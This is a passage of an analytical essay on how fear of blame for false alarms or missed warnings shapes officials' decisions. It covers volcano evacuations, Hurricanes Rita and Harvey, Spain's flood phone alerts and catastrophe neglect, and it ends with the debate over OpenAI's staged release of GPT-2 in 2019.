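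Newhall says the team feared the consequences of a false alarm, which can give a scientist a lasting reputation for recklessness. If Pinatubo had stayed quiet, Punongbayan could have lost his job, as a Philippine weather forecaster had for a smaller mistake. Newhall expected "black marks" for spending much of his programme's budget on the volcano if it didn't erupt. In 1996 members of the team wrote that they should have been "less concerned about overstating the hazard" and quicker to prepare evacuations, because the volcano had almost erupted before they were ready.

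That is the most direct evidence in the three cases that worry about a false alarm slowed people down, and it comes from people who succeeded. They don't say how many days of delay the worry caused. Newhall gives more weight to the doubts of Philippine and American officials, whom the team was still trying to convince in the last days. Smaller eruptions in clear weather on June 12 did much to convince people, but some villagers were still leaving on the morning of June 15.

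Punongbayan gave less weight to the risk to himself than the simple model of blame would predict. He raised the alert to its highest level on June 9, though some of his colleagues thought it was too early. Newhall believes, perhaps rightly, that Punongbayan knowingly risked his career to save other people. But his career could also have ended if he had waited and thousands had died, so we can't tell from the decision alone how much courage it took.

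He also told officials less about the uncertainty than his colleagues would have liked, because he thought Filipinos expected scientists to know the answer. Some of the field team were alarmed to hear him sound so sure. The prefect of Guadeloupe had done something similar with his 1 in 10,000. The prefect's choice looks foolish today and the one at Pinatubo looks wise, mainly because Pinatubo erupted. Newhall thinks the magma there could have stalled at any time until the end of May.

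Even this success included some missed warnings. A typhoon soaked the falling ash during the eruption, and most of the people who died were sheltering under roofs that collapsed from the weight. The scientists had warned about wet ash, but few people took in the warning. Ash also damaged more than a dozen aircraft over Southeast Asia. Their pilots had not heard how far it could drift.

Pinatubo was also a much easier decision than La Soufrière in one respect, because the wait before the eruption was short. The evacuation in Guadeloupe cost between $25 and $40 per person per day. At that rate, the eight days from June 7 to June 15 would have cost $200 to $320 per person, compared with $4,700 in Guadeloupe. If scientists can narrow the timing of an eruption to about a week, evacuating costs so little that even a modest probability of an eruption justifies it.

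### Whether each crisis shaped the next

Ruiz clearly influenced the response at Pinatubo. Newhall, who was there, writes that the eruptions of Mount St. Helens in 1980, Mayon in the Philippines in 1984, and Ruiz were "high in our consciousness". Because of Ruiz, the United States had strengthened the programme that sent him to Luzon. The film he showed to doubters was a rough cut that the French volcanologists Maurice and Katia Krafft had made after the Ruiz disaster, and he says it visibly helped to convince people.

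Guadeloupe's influence is less certain. LiveScience's *Pinatubo Flashback, June 8, 1991* reports Newhall's memory that earlier failures troubled the team, and then gives Guadeloupe and Ruiz as the two examples. It isn't clear whether Newhall or the reporter chose them. In his own account, Newhall mentions Guadeloupe only as the origin of a technical argument about sulphur dioxide, not as a reason to fear evacuating too soon.

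Neither Voight's summary nor the National Research Council's account of the preparations links Colombian officials' hesitation in 1985 to the money France had wasted on Guadeloupe nine years earlier. But journalists later treated Guadeloupe as the standard example of a false alarm. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Eruption Roulette* suggested that its experience might be repeated at Popocatépetl in Mexico and on Montserrat, where evacuations had dragged on without a catastrophe.

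John Tomblin is the strongest link between all three crises. He advised the evacuation of Guadeloupe, and nine years later he asked Colombia for a map and a plan. In the early 1980s he had also suggested a set of simple alert levels for a volcano in Papua New Guinea. Newhall and his colleagues drew on those levels in Alaska in 1989 and 1990, and that experience helped prepare them for Pinatubo. Tomblin's career suggests that experts carried methods from one volcano to the next, but it is little evidence of whether fear of a false alarm spread among officials in the same way.

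### How much three famous volcanoes can show

People remember these crises because each was extreme: one of the century's most expensive evacuations, its second-deadliest eruption, and one of its greatest rescues. Officials rarely become famous for waiting and being lucky, or for evacuating a village for a weekend and then apologising for the false alarm.

The same problem affects Beauducel and Besson's comparison of La Soufrière with Pinatubo, Mount St. Helens, Unzen in Japan and Soufrière Hills on Montserrat. At the other four, magma followed the first steam explosion by about seven weeks to six months. But those four are well known because they erupted, so they may not be typical, and the comparison doesn't disprove the idea that steam explosions are usually harmless. It does show that an official who evacuates at the first steam explosion may have to keep people away for half a year.

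Mount St. Helens also shows how much an official's reputation can depend on timing. In May 1980, homeowners near the volcano demanded to fetch their belongings, and the authorities gave in. They escorted one group into the closed zone on May 17 and had a second ready to go the next morning when the volcano erupted. If it had erupted a day earlier, those officials might now be as notorious as Armero's. To find out whether fear of a false alarm usually delays evacuations, researchers would need to study every restless volcano near a town, including the many that did not erupt, and record what officials knew on the days they decided to wait.

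## Do officials overreact after a missed warning?

An official who has just seen a colleague blamed for warning too late has a new reason to warn early. In the simple model, her M has risen and her F hasn't, so her threshold falls. This is an improvement if she used to wait too long, but the threshold can fall too far. People often cite the response to Hurricane Rita, which threatened Texas less than a month after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, as an example of such overcorrection.

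### Katrina and the flight from Rita

Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,200 people in August 2005. The mayor of New Orleans, Ray Nagin, ordered an evacuation only one day before it arrived. *Experts Refuse to Second-Guess Decision Not to Evacuate Houston* (Claims Journal, 2017) reports that critics said he and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, should have acted sooner. Katrina counts as a missed warning because the order came late. South Carolina has since estimated that clearing the Charleston area before a major hurricane would take at least 27 hours.

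By September 21, Rita was a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, and forecasters expected it to hit near the middle of the Texas coast. That day Governor Rick Perry told everyone along 300 miles of coast to leave. Houston's mayor, Bill White, said, "Don't follow the example of New Orleans." The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that officials ordered more than 1.3 million people out of beach cities and low-lying areas, but an estimated 3.7 million tried to leave.

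The traffic jam north of Houston stretched for over 100 miles in heat of about 100°F (38°C). Drivers turned off their air conditioning to save petrol, and many ran out anyway. Rita then weakened and turned. It came ashore near the Louisiana border on September 24 as a Category 3 and did hardly any damage to Houston.

### How many people the evacuation killed

Baker (2017), in *Reflection on Lessons Learned*, attributes more than 100 of at least 119 deaths to the evacuation. Other counts are lower. A 2006 report to Texas legislators connected it with more than 60 of 100 deaths. The state later linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of them before the hurricane reached Texas, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*

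In the worst incident, 23 nursing home patients died when their bus caught fire on the motorway. Ten other people died of overheating, and some died in road accidents. The National Weather Service listed at least 34 indirect deaths in one Houston-area entry, most of them from heat or, among elderly people, the strain of being moved.

The totals differ partly because someone has to decide what caused each death. In Texas City, a man fell and suffocated two days before Rita arrived, apparently while preparing for it (Firehouse's *Number of Deaths Related to Rita Difficult to Determine*). A count of deaths before the storm would include him, but a count of deaths on the road would not. Harris County, which includes most of Houston, attributed 33 deaths to Rita and said none had happened in the storm itself.

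### Orders, fear and traffic

The formal orders covered only about a third of the people who left, but officials had some influence on the rest too. Some of them lived in places where Perry had urged evacuation without ordering it, and White's remark about New Orleans may have frightened people well outside the danger zone.

Six months after Hurricane Rita, Zhang, Morss and colleagues asked 120 coastal residents about their decisions for *An In-Person Survey Investigating Public Perceptions of and Responses to Hurricane Rita*. About 80% said the authorities had told people in their area to leave. Of the 109 evacuees who gave a main reason for leaving, 17 named an order, 33 the hurricane or its forecast, 31 safety and 11 Katrina. When asked directly, 55% of all respondents said Katrina had influenced them. The students who ran the survey approached people on beaches and in shops, so these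 percentages may not hold for the whole coast. They still suggest that many people would have left whatever officials said.

Poor planning made the crowding worse. Public Health Watch reports that local governments had no evacuation zones to let people nearest the sea leave first. Families from Galveston, an island city, sat behind cars from inland suburbs. The state took more than a day to open the inbound lanes of the main motorways to outbound traffic because workers had to barricade more than 100 ramps.

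Hurricane Ike tested the state's new plans in 2008. More than 1.5 million people fled, and the average trip took six to eight hours, compared with 18 to 24 before Rita. Seven people died before Ike arrived, or about one for every 210,000 evacuees, compared with one for every 50,000 before Rita. Fewer cars on the road account for some of the improvement, and without the bus fire Rita's rate would have been about one in 74,000. Even so, better planning probably prevented many deaths.

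The orders themselves look defensible. Suppose officials had expected an evacuation to kill 100 people and had put the chance of a direct hit on Houston and Galveston at one in ten. Evacuating would have saved lives on average if it prevented more than 1,000 deaths in a direct hit. That was plausible for low-lying areas so soon after Katrina, but much less so for suburbs far from the sea. The most harmful overreaction was therefore by residents who didn't need to leave, though officials had encouraged their fear and had no good plan for the traffic.

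Some experts considered the evacuation a success. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane lessons*, Tricia Wachtendorf of the University of Delaware praised it for moving so many people despite the delays. Michael Lindell of Texas A&M University said that hurricane experts had previously had to "browbeat" mayors and governors into evacuating. If he was right, officials had been too reluctant to order evacuations before Katrina, and at least part of the change was overdue.

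But both spoke while residents were still driving home, and the article doesn't mention the deaths. Moving people is also a poor measure of success when many are stuck in traffic. Zhang and colleagues point out that if Rita had hit Houston directly, it could have caught a great many people on the road.

### Houston stays put for Harvey

Most of the 111 evacuees Zhang and colleagues interviewed did not regret leaving. Only 11 said they would probably or definitely stay next time, while 32 said they would leave earlier. But when Ike came, tens of thousands of people refused orders to evacuate, many because they remembered Rita. Eric Pallares had spent 25 hours driving to Dallas in 2005 with his newborn son. He stayed home for Ike, and a foot of water came into his house.

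Houston's leaders also remembered Rita when Hurricane Harvey approached in August 2017. Harvey was heading for the coast about 175 miles from Houston, and forecasters predicted catastrophic flooding across southeastern Texas. Governor Greg Abbott suggested that people in Houston leave, but Mayor Sylvester Turner told them to stay. Harvey dropped more than 50 inches (127 cm) of rain on parts of the Houston area, flooded thousands of homes and killed more than 80 people in all, according to The Texas Tribune (2017). Turner defended his decision by saying that nobody could put 6.5 million people on the road, and he repeatedly mentioned Rita.

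Turner had other good reasons not to order an evacuation. Before a hurricane, officials know which areas the sea could flood, but Harvey threatened Houston mainly with rain, and Ed Emmett, Harris County's chief executive, said nobody knew where it would fall (NHPR's *Why Didn't Officials Order The Evacuation Of Houston?* (2017)). Driving in a flood is also dangerous. Seven of the 22 people who died in Houston during a tropical storm in 2001 drowned in their cars. In the AP story carried by Claims Journal, experts said clearing the city would take at least 36 to 48 hours. The head of the federal emergency agency, who had no local reputation to defend, said it would take days. Turner might have made the same choice if Rita had never happened.

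A rough calculation supports him. If 6.5 million people had left and died at the rate seen before Rita, about 130 would have died, more than Harvey killed. The figure would be about 30 at Ike's rate, but the roads were dry when people fled Ike. An evacuation also couldn't have saved everyone Harvey killed, since some were far from Houston.

But Turner could have ordered a smaller evacuation. The Federalist (2017), a conservative magazine, argued that the lesson of Rita was to avoid a general evacuation, not every evacuation. Harris County's plan allowed for moving "all or any part" of the population, and some people would have needed to move only to the upper floors of a taller building. Days into the flood, officials told six neighbourhoods to evacuate as two reservoirs overflowed, according to *Why was Houston not evacuated before Hurricane Harvey?* Moving those residents while the roads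 were dry would have been safer, if officials could have identified the neighbourhoods in time.

Turner and county officials had agreed to order an evacuation for wind strong enough to destroy buildings or a storm surge that could devastate low-lying areas. The forecast for Houston included neither. They had no such rule for rain, although the city had already had three major rain floods in two years. Rita's influence is easier to see in the lack of a rule for rain than in the refusal to empty the city, because Turner kept arguing against moving everybody when some critics wanted to move only the people most at risk.

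Nine years after Harvey, officials on the coast are still reluctant to order mass evacuations. Jesse Ryholt, who coordinates emergency management for Galveston County, told Public Health Watch that it would "really, really take a lot" for the county to order one.

### Spain's phone alerts before and after Valencia

A more recent case is the Valencia floods of October 2024, when the regional government sent its phone alert after 8 p.m. Jorge Suárez, an emergency official, testified that he had drafted a text by 5:45 p.m. Officials then argued over the wording, held a video call with mayors and corrected accents in Spanish and Valencian before sending it. He said that Salomé Pradas, the minister in charge, opposed sending it without the mayors' knowledge (Rallo (2025), in *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*).

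Pradas has said she didn't know the phone alert system existed until the day of the flood, according to Ara's *Why is the government increasingly using emergency alerts on mobile phones?* (2025). If that is true, Spain's recent row over a false alarm can hardly have made her afraid to use it. In September 2023 the Madrid region sent its first mass phone alert, and less rain fell than forecasters had expected. Juanma Moreno, president of Andalusia, said that a public body warning of extreme danger "must be very sure". Madrid's president, Isabel Díaz Ayuso, replied with the preparedness paradox, asking people to consider what the alert had prevented.

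The criminal investigation has since given Spanish officials a strong reason to fear a missed warning. The judge believes an alert telling people to go upstairs could have saved lives (Barrionuevo, 2026, *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*). Officials sent subsequent alerts much earlier in the day or the night before.

| Place and date | Forecast | Phone alert | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
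| Málaga province, November 12–13, 2024 | Red warning from 10 a.m. on the 13th | 10:35 p.m. on the 12th | Flooded homes and a flooded hospital |
| Valencia, November 13, 2024 | Red warning from 9 p.m., 40–70% probability | 5:01 p.m. and 7:46 p.m. | Limited damage |
| Valencia, September 28–29, 2025 | 70% chance of very heavy, persistent rain | 3:28 p.m. on the 28th | No major problems, though a ravine overflowed and rescuers saved two people from cars |

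La Marea's *La alerta roja vuelve a València en una DANA* (2024) gives the times for 2024. Moreno's own government sent the Málaga alert and moved more than 4,000 people out of their homes, and this time a river did burst its banks. The judge in the Valencia case has asked for a report on the September 2025 alert so that she can compare it with the late one (Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment*). Officials therefore know that a prompt alert may be used as evidence about an earlier slow one.

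It is harder to show that alerts have also become more frequent. Catalonia, the neighbouring region, sent 29 alerts in 2023 and 36 in 2024. In 2025 it sent 59 for real dangers and another 16 as drills, according to Catalan News' *Catalonia issues five emergency mobile alerts in storm-hit January* (2026). The 2024 figure seems to include drills, so the increase may be larger than it looks. But the system was new, and its use was already growing before the Valencia flood. Of the 85 real alerts Catalonia had sent between the system's start and August 2025, 57 concerned wildfires and only 20 floods, so a bad fire season probably explains much of the rise.

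The September 2025 alert doesn't look like an overcorrection. A phone message disrupts people very little, and a 70% chance of dangerous rain is ample reason to send one. School closures are more disruptive. That Monday, 243 Valencian councils closed their schools and more than half a million pupils stayed at home, according to AFP's *Rain alert level lowered in eastern Spain* (2025). Whether the closures were worthwhile depends on the chance of a deadly flood. That chance was lower than the 70% chance of heavy rain, but the weather agency's notice did not include a figure for it.

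### How to tell overcorrection from learning

More false alarms after a missed warning don't prove that officials have overcorrected, because lowering a threshold that was too high also produces more of them. To judge, we need to compare the probability at which officials now act with the cost-loss ratio (C/L). Suppose that ratio is 10% for closing schools. A council that used to wait for a 60% chance of a dangerous flood and now closes schools at 20% has improved, even though parents will see many more needless closures. If it now closes them at 2%, it has overcorrected.

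For Valencia, researchers could list every severe rain warning for several years before and after October 2024, with its probability, and record whether the region sent an alert. They would have to include the warnings after which nothing happened. The same method could test whether mayors overreacted when they emptied towns in Garfagnana after the L'Aquila convictions, or whether OpenAI overreacted after it changed its rule for contacting the police.

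Officials may also be overreacting if they apply a lesson where it doesn't fit. Hurricane Rita showed that evacuating a huge city in a rush can kill people. That lesson was relevant to Hurricane Harvey, but much less relevant to moving a few thousand people who live beside a reservoir. If officials become reluctant to order either kind of evacuation, they are probably reacting to the memory of a disaster without working out what caused the deaths.

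Officials can also learn to make alarms less harmful or more accurate, so that they don't have to trade one error for the other. Evacuation zones and reversed motorway lanes made it less dangerous to leave before Ike. Catalonia is working on a pre-alert with a softer sound for situations without immediate danger, which should make an early message less alarming if the danger passes. Changes like these justify a lower threshold because they reduce C.

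Finally, if Valencia's officials gradually go back to waiting for near-certainty as memories fade, even though floods are no less dangerous and alerts no more disruptive, then fear of blame was probably behind much of their earlier haste.

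## Does blame favour inaction against catastrophes that have never happened?

Floods and hurricanes recur, so an official who waits too long knows people will compare her with whoever handled the last one. No government has yet had to answer for a large asteroid strike on a city or a man-made plague that killed millions. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argues that governments neglect dangers like these.

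Posner's figures show how low the alarm threshold should be. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, summarises them in a 2005 review of the book. Posner valued a life at only $50,000, to show that his case didn't depend on a high figure, and counted six billion people alive plus six billion yet to be born. On those assumptions, human extinction would cost $600 trillion. A $1 billion precaution that was certain to prevent it would have a cost-loss ratio of one in 600,000. An official who waited until the probability of extinction reached 30%, or even 1%, would act far too late.

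### Why waiting can be safer for the official

An official who orders a precaution spends money or disrupts lives immediately, and her name is on the order. If she evacuates a town before a flood, she can cite a forecast and her predecessors' decisions. She has neither for an unprecedented threat, so critics can more easily dismiss the alarm as her personal opinion. If the precaution hurts somebody, omission bias may add to the blame.

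But some precautions are too cheap to get anyone into trouble. Posner reported in *Panic & predictability*, a 2006 article for The Jerusalem Post, that NASA was spending $4 million a year, out of a budget of more than $10 billion, on mapping large asteroids that come dangerously close to Earth. It's hard to imagine an official losing her job for doubling that, so fear of blame explains little of this neglect. Another of Posner's explanations fits better, that officials have so much to deal with that they ignore any risk below a certain level.

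The preparedness paradox also gives officials a reason to wait. Healy and Malhotra suggest a version of it as one possible reason American voters rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness.

Voters may care more about prevention than that finding implies. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Governors who spent on prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as those who spent on relief.

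The survey told respondents what a governor had spent on prevention, but few voters know this in real elections. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. A politician who believes that has a reason to wait, even if she's wrong. The survey asked about natural disasters and epidemics, so we can't assume that voters would support prevention as much for a danger nobody has experienced.

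Many people can share the blame for waiting, while a person who raises a false alarm may be blamed alone. Suppose ten agencies could each have warned of a disaster and the public divides the blame equally. Each agency head's M falls from 7 to 0.7, and with F still at 3, her threshold rises from 30% to 81%. Posner describes a similar problem in paying for protection against global risks, where small countries hope that large ones will pay and large ones hold back to avoid encouraging them. But blame isn't always divided equally. After L'Aquila, only one of the people who had attended the meeting ended up with a conviction.

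### When the disaster comes after the official has left

A once-in-a-century disaster is as likely to happen this year as in any other, but it will probably not happen during any one politician's term. Posner argues that politicians discount it because it is unlikely to damage their careers.

To include this in the model, let s be the chance that people hold the official to account if the disaster comes. Her expected blame for staying quiet falls from pM to psM, so she does better by raising the alarm when

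p > F/(F+sM).

| Chance of being held to account (s) | Threshold if F = 3 and M = 7 | Threshold if F = 1 and M = 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 9% |

Even an official who would be ruined by a missed warning can be slow to act if she is unlikely to be in office when the catastrophe happens.

New Orleans gives a rough idea of how small s can be. Posner (2008) notes in *Public policy towards catastrophe* that before Hurricane Katrina, the Army Corps of Engineers put the chance of the city flooding at 0.33% a year, which adds up to almost 10% over thirty years. The chance during a single four-year term is about 1.3%. So if the city floods within the thirty years, the chance that it does so in a given mayor's term is about 14%. With F at 3 and M at 7, a mayor who is blamed only for floods during her own term has a threshold of about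 75%.

The formula may even understate how much blame favours inaction, because it assumes that people never blame her for an alarm if the disaster eventually comes. If the disaster comes ten years after she leaves, people may have blamed her for wasting public money throughout those ten years. If people judge the alarm only by what happens during her term, her threshold becomes F/(s(F+M)). That is 60% when s is 0.5, and once s falls below 0.3, no probability is high enough to make her act.

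Leaving office doesn't always protect an official, as the investigation into the Valencia flood shows. Short terms also matter less for common disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness in the United States prevents about $15 of damage in total, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. So about half the benefit arrives while voters can still reward the government that paid for it. For a danger that strikes once in several centuries, hardly any of the benefit would arrive that soon. Rendall (2022) similarly argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that nuclear war is inevitable in the long run if nobody does anything, yet each government may leave the problem to the next.

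### When nobody is left to assign blame

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no voters, courts or newspapers, so s would be zero. After a slightly less extreme one, survivors might have more urgent needs than an inquiry. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, says one cause of neglect is "underdeterrence", a legal term for when the prospect of punishment is too weak to discourage harmful behaviour.

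But the official would die too, and presumably wants to avoid that. How much this affects her decision depends on how likely she thinks her alarm is to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose she values her life at 1,000 on the scale where F is 3, and thinks her alarm has a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Staying quiet then adds 10 to her expected loss if the danger is real. With s at zero, her threshold is 3/13, or 23%. Self-preservation gives her some reason to act, but far less than the public interest requires.

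### Why officials sometimes do too much

People may blame an official for inaction before any disaster happens, though everything so far assumes they do so only afterwards. Just before leaving office in January 2001, the Clinton administration moved to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the change, then gave in after a public outcry. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, use this as an example of "action bias", which they think becomes more likely when officials can win credit for acting or be blamed for not acting.

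Suppose the official immediately receives an amount of blame B for doing nothing. Her threshold becomes (F−B)/(F+sM). If F is 3, M is 7 and s is 0.1, a B of 2 lowers it from 81% to 27%. If B is 3 or more, she acts however unlikely the danger is. She faces this blame even if she leaves office before the disaster comes.

People's demand for action against a risk can depend little on its probability. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. In one experiment that Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%.

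Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked 67 Harvard law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in water. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others read a gruesome one.

| Risk of cancer | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |

A tenfold increase in risk quadrupled the average payment in one case and hardly changed it in the other. Each group had only 13 to 20 students, so the exact amounts don't mean much, but the pattern matches the shock experiment.

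This supports the idea that dread leads to overreaction, but only for dangers that people can picture. Zeckhauser and Sunstein themselves say that when no example comes to mind, people tend to give the risk too little attention. Sunstein's example is earthquake insurance. The share of people who have it rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. Economists disagree about whether people generally give unlikely disasters too much attention or too little (Becker, 2010, *The Gulf Oil Leak and Optimal Safety Precautions*), but both sides can be right about different disasters.

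People can picture a catastrophe that has never happened. In March 1979 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania leaked radioactive material. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear disaster, had come out that same month. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the public reaction for a thirty-year halt in the construction of new American nuclear plants, and argue that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more harm. Rising costs had already put utilities off nuclear power, so the accident probably wasn't the only cause. Still, the halt is a better example of precaution against an unprecedented catastrophe than the 1976 swine flu campaign, because officials in 1976 were thinking of the 1918 pandemic.

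### Counter-terrorism after 2001

Political scientists use the term "disproportionate policy response" for a reaction that is much too strong or too weak for the threat. American spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001 is a popular example of overreaction. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart put the increase in domestic counter-terrorism spending at $75 billion a year, which they consider conservative. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they calculated that to be worth the money, the extra security would have to stop more than four attacks a day like the failed 2010 car bombing in New York's Times Square.

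The Cato Institute (2022), a think tank that generally favours smaller government, calculated that domestic counter-terrorism spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost, if each life is valued at $15 million. Terrorists had killed about a dozen people a year in the United States since 2001.

Those dozen people died despite the spending, and nobody can count the people who would have died without it, so the comparison doesn't prove that the money was wasted. But defenders who justify the spending by the danger of a single attack that would kill 100,000 people, for instance, have to make the demanding assumption that it cuts the chance of such an attack by almost five percentage points every year.

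Blame helps to explain the excess. Government Executive's *Security Theater* (2007) describes a civil servant who assesses applications for security grants. If she exaggerates the danger and approves the grant, taxpayers pay for it. If she refuses and terrorists strike, she may get the blame. Her F is close to zero, so she has a strong reason to approve.

Some elected politicians may have spent money to avoid blame they would never have faced. Another Cato Institute article argues that public opinion drove the new measures more than politicians did, but Mueller and Stewart say that voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism.

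None of this is good evidence about unprecedented catastrophes, though. Americans had just watched the September 11 attacks on television, and governments were reacting to a missed warning, much as Texas did after Katrina.

### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, thinks people are far too afraid of raising an alarm that comes to nothing. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, she argues, it's worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to prevent it. This is the cost-loss rule with C at 1 and L at 100, since 99 false alarms and one real one are together as bad as losing the flock. Grace points out that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas she is defending honest warnings about unlikely dangers.

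The argument assumes that people will still respond to the hundredth alarm. If each false alarm made 2% of the remaining listeners give up, only about 14% would respond to a real one after 99 false ones. Posner worries about this too, according to Wiener's review, while the biologist Jared Diamond sides with Grace, arguing that a system with no false alarms would miss some real dangers. The argument also assumes that the people who respond find it worthwhile. A shepherd may gladly accept 99 false alarms to save his flock, but his neighbours have to run up the hill each time for sheep they don't own.

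Grace recognises that her argument could give alarmists an excuse for any number of failed warnings. Her answer is to keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them. That should work for weather forecasters, but it's much harder for catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. The first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten quiet years, and the second a 99.9% chance. A quiet decade would therefore give us almost no reason to trust one expert more than the other, though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. We could score them on more frequent events instead, but someone good at predicting floods may not be good at predicting global catastrophes.

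Grace also assumes that every false alarm does the same small amount of harm, but responses to catastrophic threats can themselves be dangerous. Wiener points out that trying to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces, which might be more likely to hit the Earth. If each response had a 1% chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, the average harm from a false alarm would double, and only 49 false alarms would be worth accepting. Zeckhauser and Sunstein consider the Iraq War partly an overreaction to September 11 that did far more harm than the attacks. If a false alarm led to a response that harmful, even one would not be worth accepting.

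So Grace is right that a single false alarm shouldn't ruin anyone's reputation. Her argument is strongest for precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as monitoring a threat or preparing a plan. It's much weaker for wars, or for vaccinating a whole population before a virus has spread.

### When blame leads to waiting and when to acting

Blame probably favours inaction against most catastrophes that have never happened, but not against all of them. It probably favours waiting when people can't easily picture the danger, the precaution is expensive and visible, and the disaster is likely to happen in another official's term. Most unprecedented catastrophes are hard to picture and unlikely in any given year, so they more often meet these conditions. Blame probably favours acting when the danger frightens the public into demanding a response, especially if someone other than the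 official pays for it. A film or a near miss can create that demand within weeks, without making the catastrophe any more likely.

Even this limited conclusion rests more on reasoning than on evidence. To test it, researchers would need to measure F, M, s and B for the same officials, and to separate fear of blame from simple inattention, as in the case of NASA's asteroid budget. They would also need to start from threats that experts had identified in advance, instead of choosing famous failures afterwards. They could then compare dangers that cause the same average loss per year but strike at different intervals. If short terms of office are the problem, governments should spend less on the rarer dangers, and the gap should be widest where officials change jobs most often. If vividness matters more, spending should rise after films and near misses, whoever is in office.

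## How have AI companies been blamed for false alarms and missed warnings?

The AI catastrophe that people fear most has not happened, but critics have blamed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for a false alarm and a missed warning on a smaller scale. In 2019 they accused it of exaggerating the danger of a program that wrote text. In 2026 Canadian politicians and bereaved families accused it of failing to warn the police about a user who later killed eight people.

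### The model OpenAI held back

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model and the training data and code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news stories, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

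OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model over concerns about misuse, but admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Other researchers could also build their own copy. But OpenAI expected such concerns to grow and wanted researchers to start discussing what they should publish. It promised to discuss its policy publicly again in six months.

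In May it switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each. Larger versions have more parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published |
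| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the company became more willing to publish the full model because people found its text only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by then, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

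Much of the criticism in 2019 concerned how OpenAI had explained its decision to withhold the model. EFF, an American digital rights group, left open whether the decision was right. It complained that a few journalists had tried the full model before outside researchers could, and that one outlet then ran a headline telling readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without properly assessing them. It had also called its decision "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. EFF pointed out that no manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to fake news, so the secrecy had no obvious end date.

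Other people argued about the decision itself. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and a defence of the company, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A former OpenAI intern discussed that accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He had been shocked by how good the model was. In 2016 he had searched the output of his own team's models for a single sentence that sounded plausible.

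### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

No disaster followed the full release of GPT-2, so in that sense the warning about it was a false alarm. OpenAI also found no misuse before November, but that is weaker evidence because few outsiders had the full model until then.

OpenAI warned that models like GPT-2 would make fake text cheap to produce, and that the problem would probably get worse. It never predicted a disaster, and its announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which The Gradient attributes to the media coverage. People have since used much better models to write spam and propaganda. The warning was premature for GPT-2 but roughly right about its successors, so anyone who cites the episode as proof that AI warnings are hype is leaving out what OpenAI wrote about later models.

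The precaution also caused little disruption and was easy to reverse. Researchers waited nine months for a model they could partly study in the meantime. OpenAI had set a date for reviewing its decision, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might stop the full release. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have made that kind of commitment before the 1976 swine flu campaign.

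It is less clear how much the delay achieved. OpenAI never estimated how likely serious misuse was or how much harm it would do, so nobody can compare the risk with the cost-loss ratio. By August it had talked to more than five groups that had made their own copies of GPT-2, though some of them also held back their largest models. OpenAI used part of the time to build a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but the company thought a useful detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

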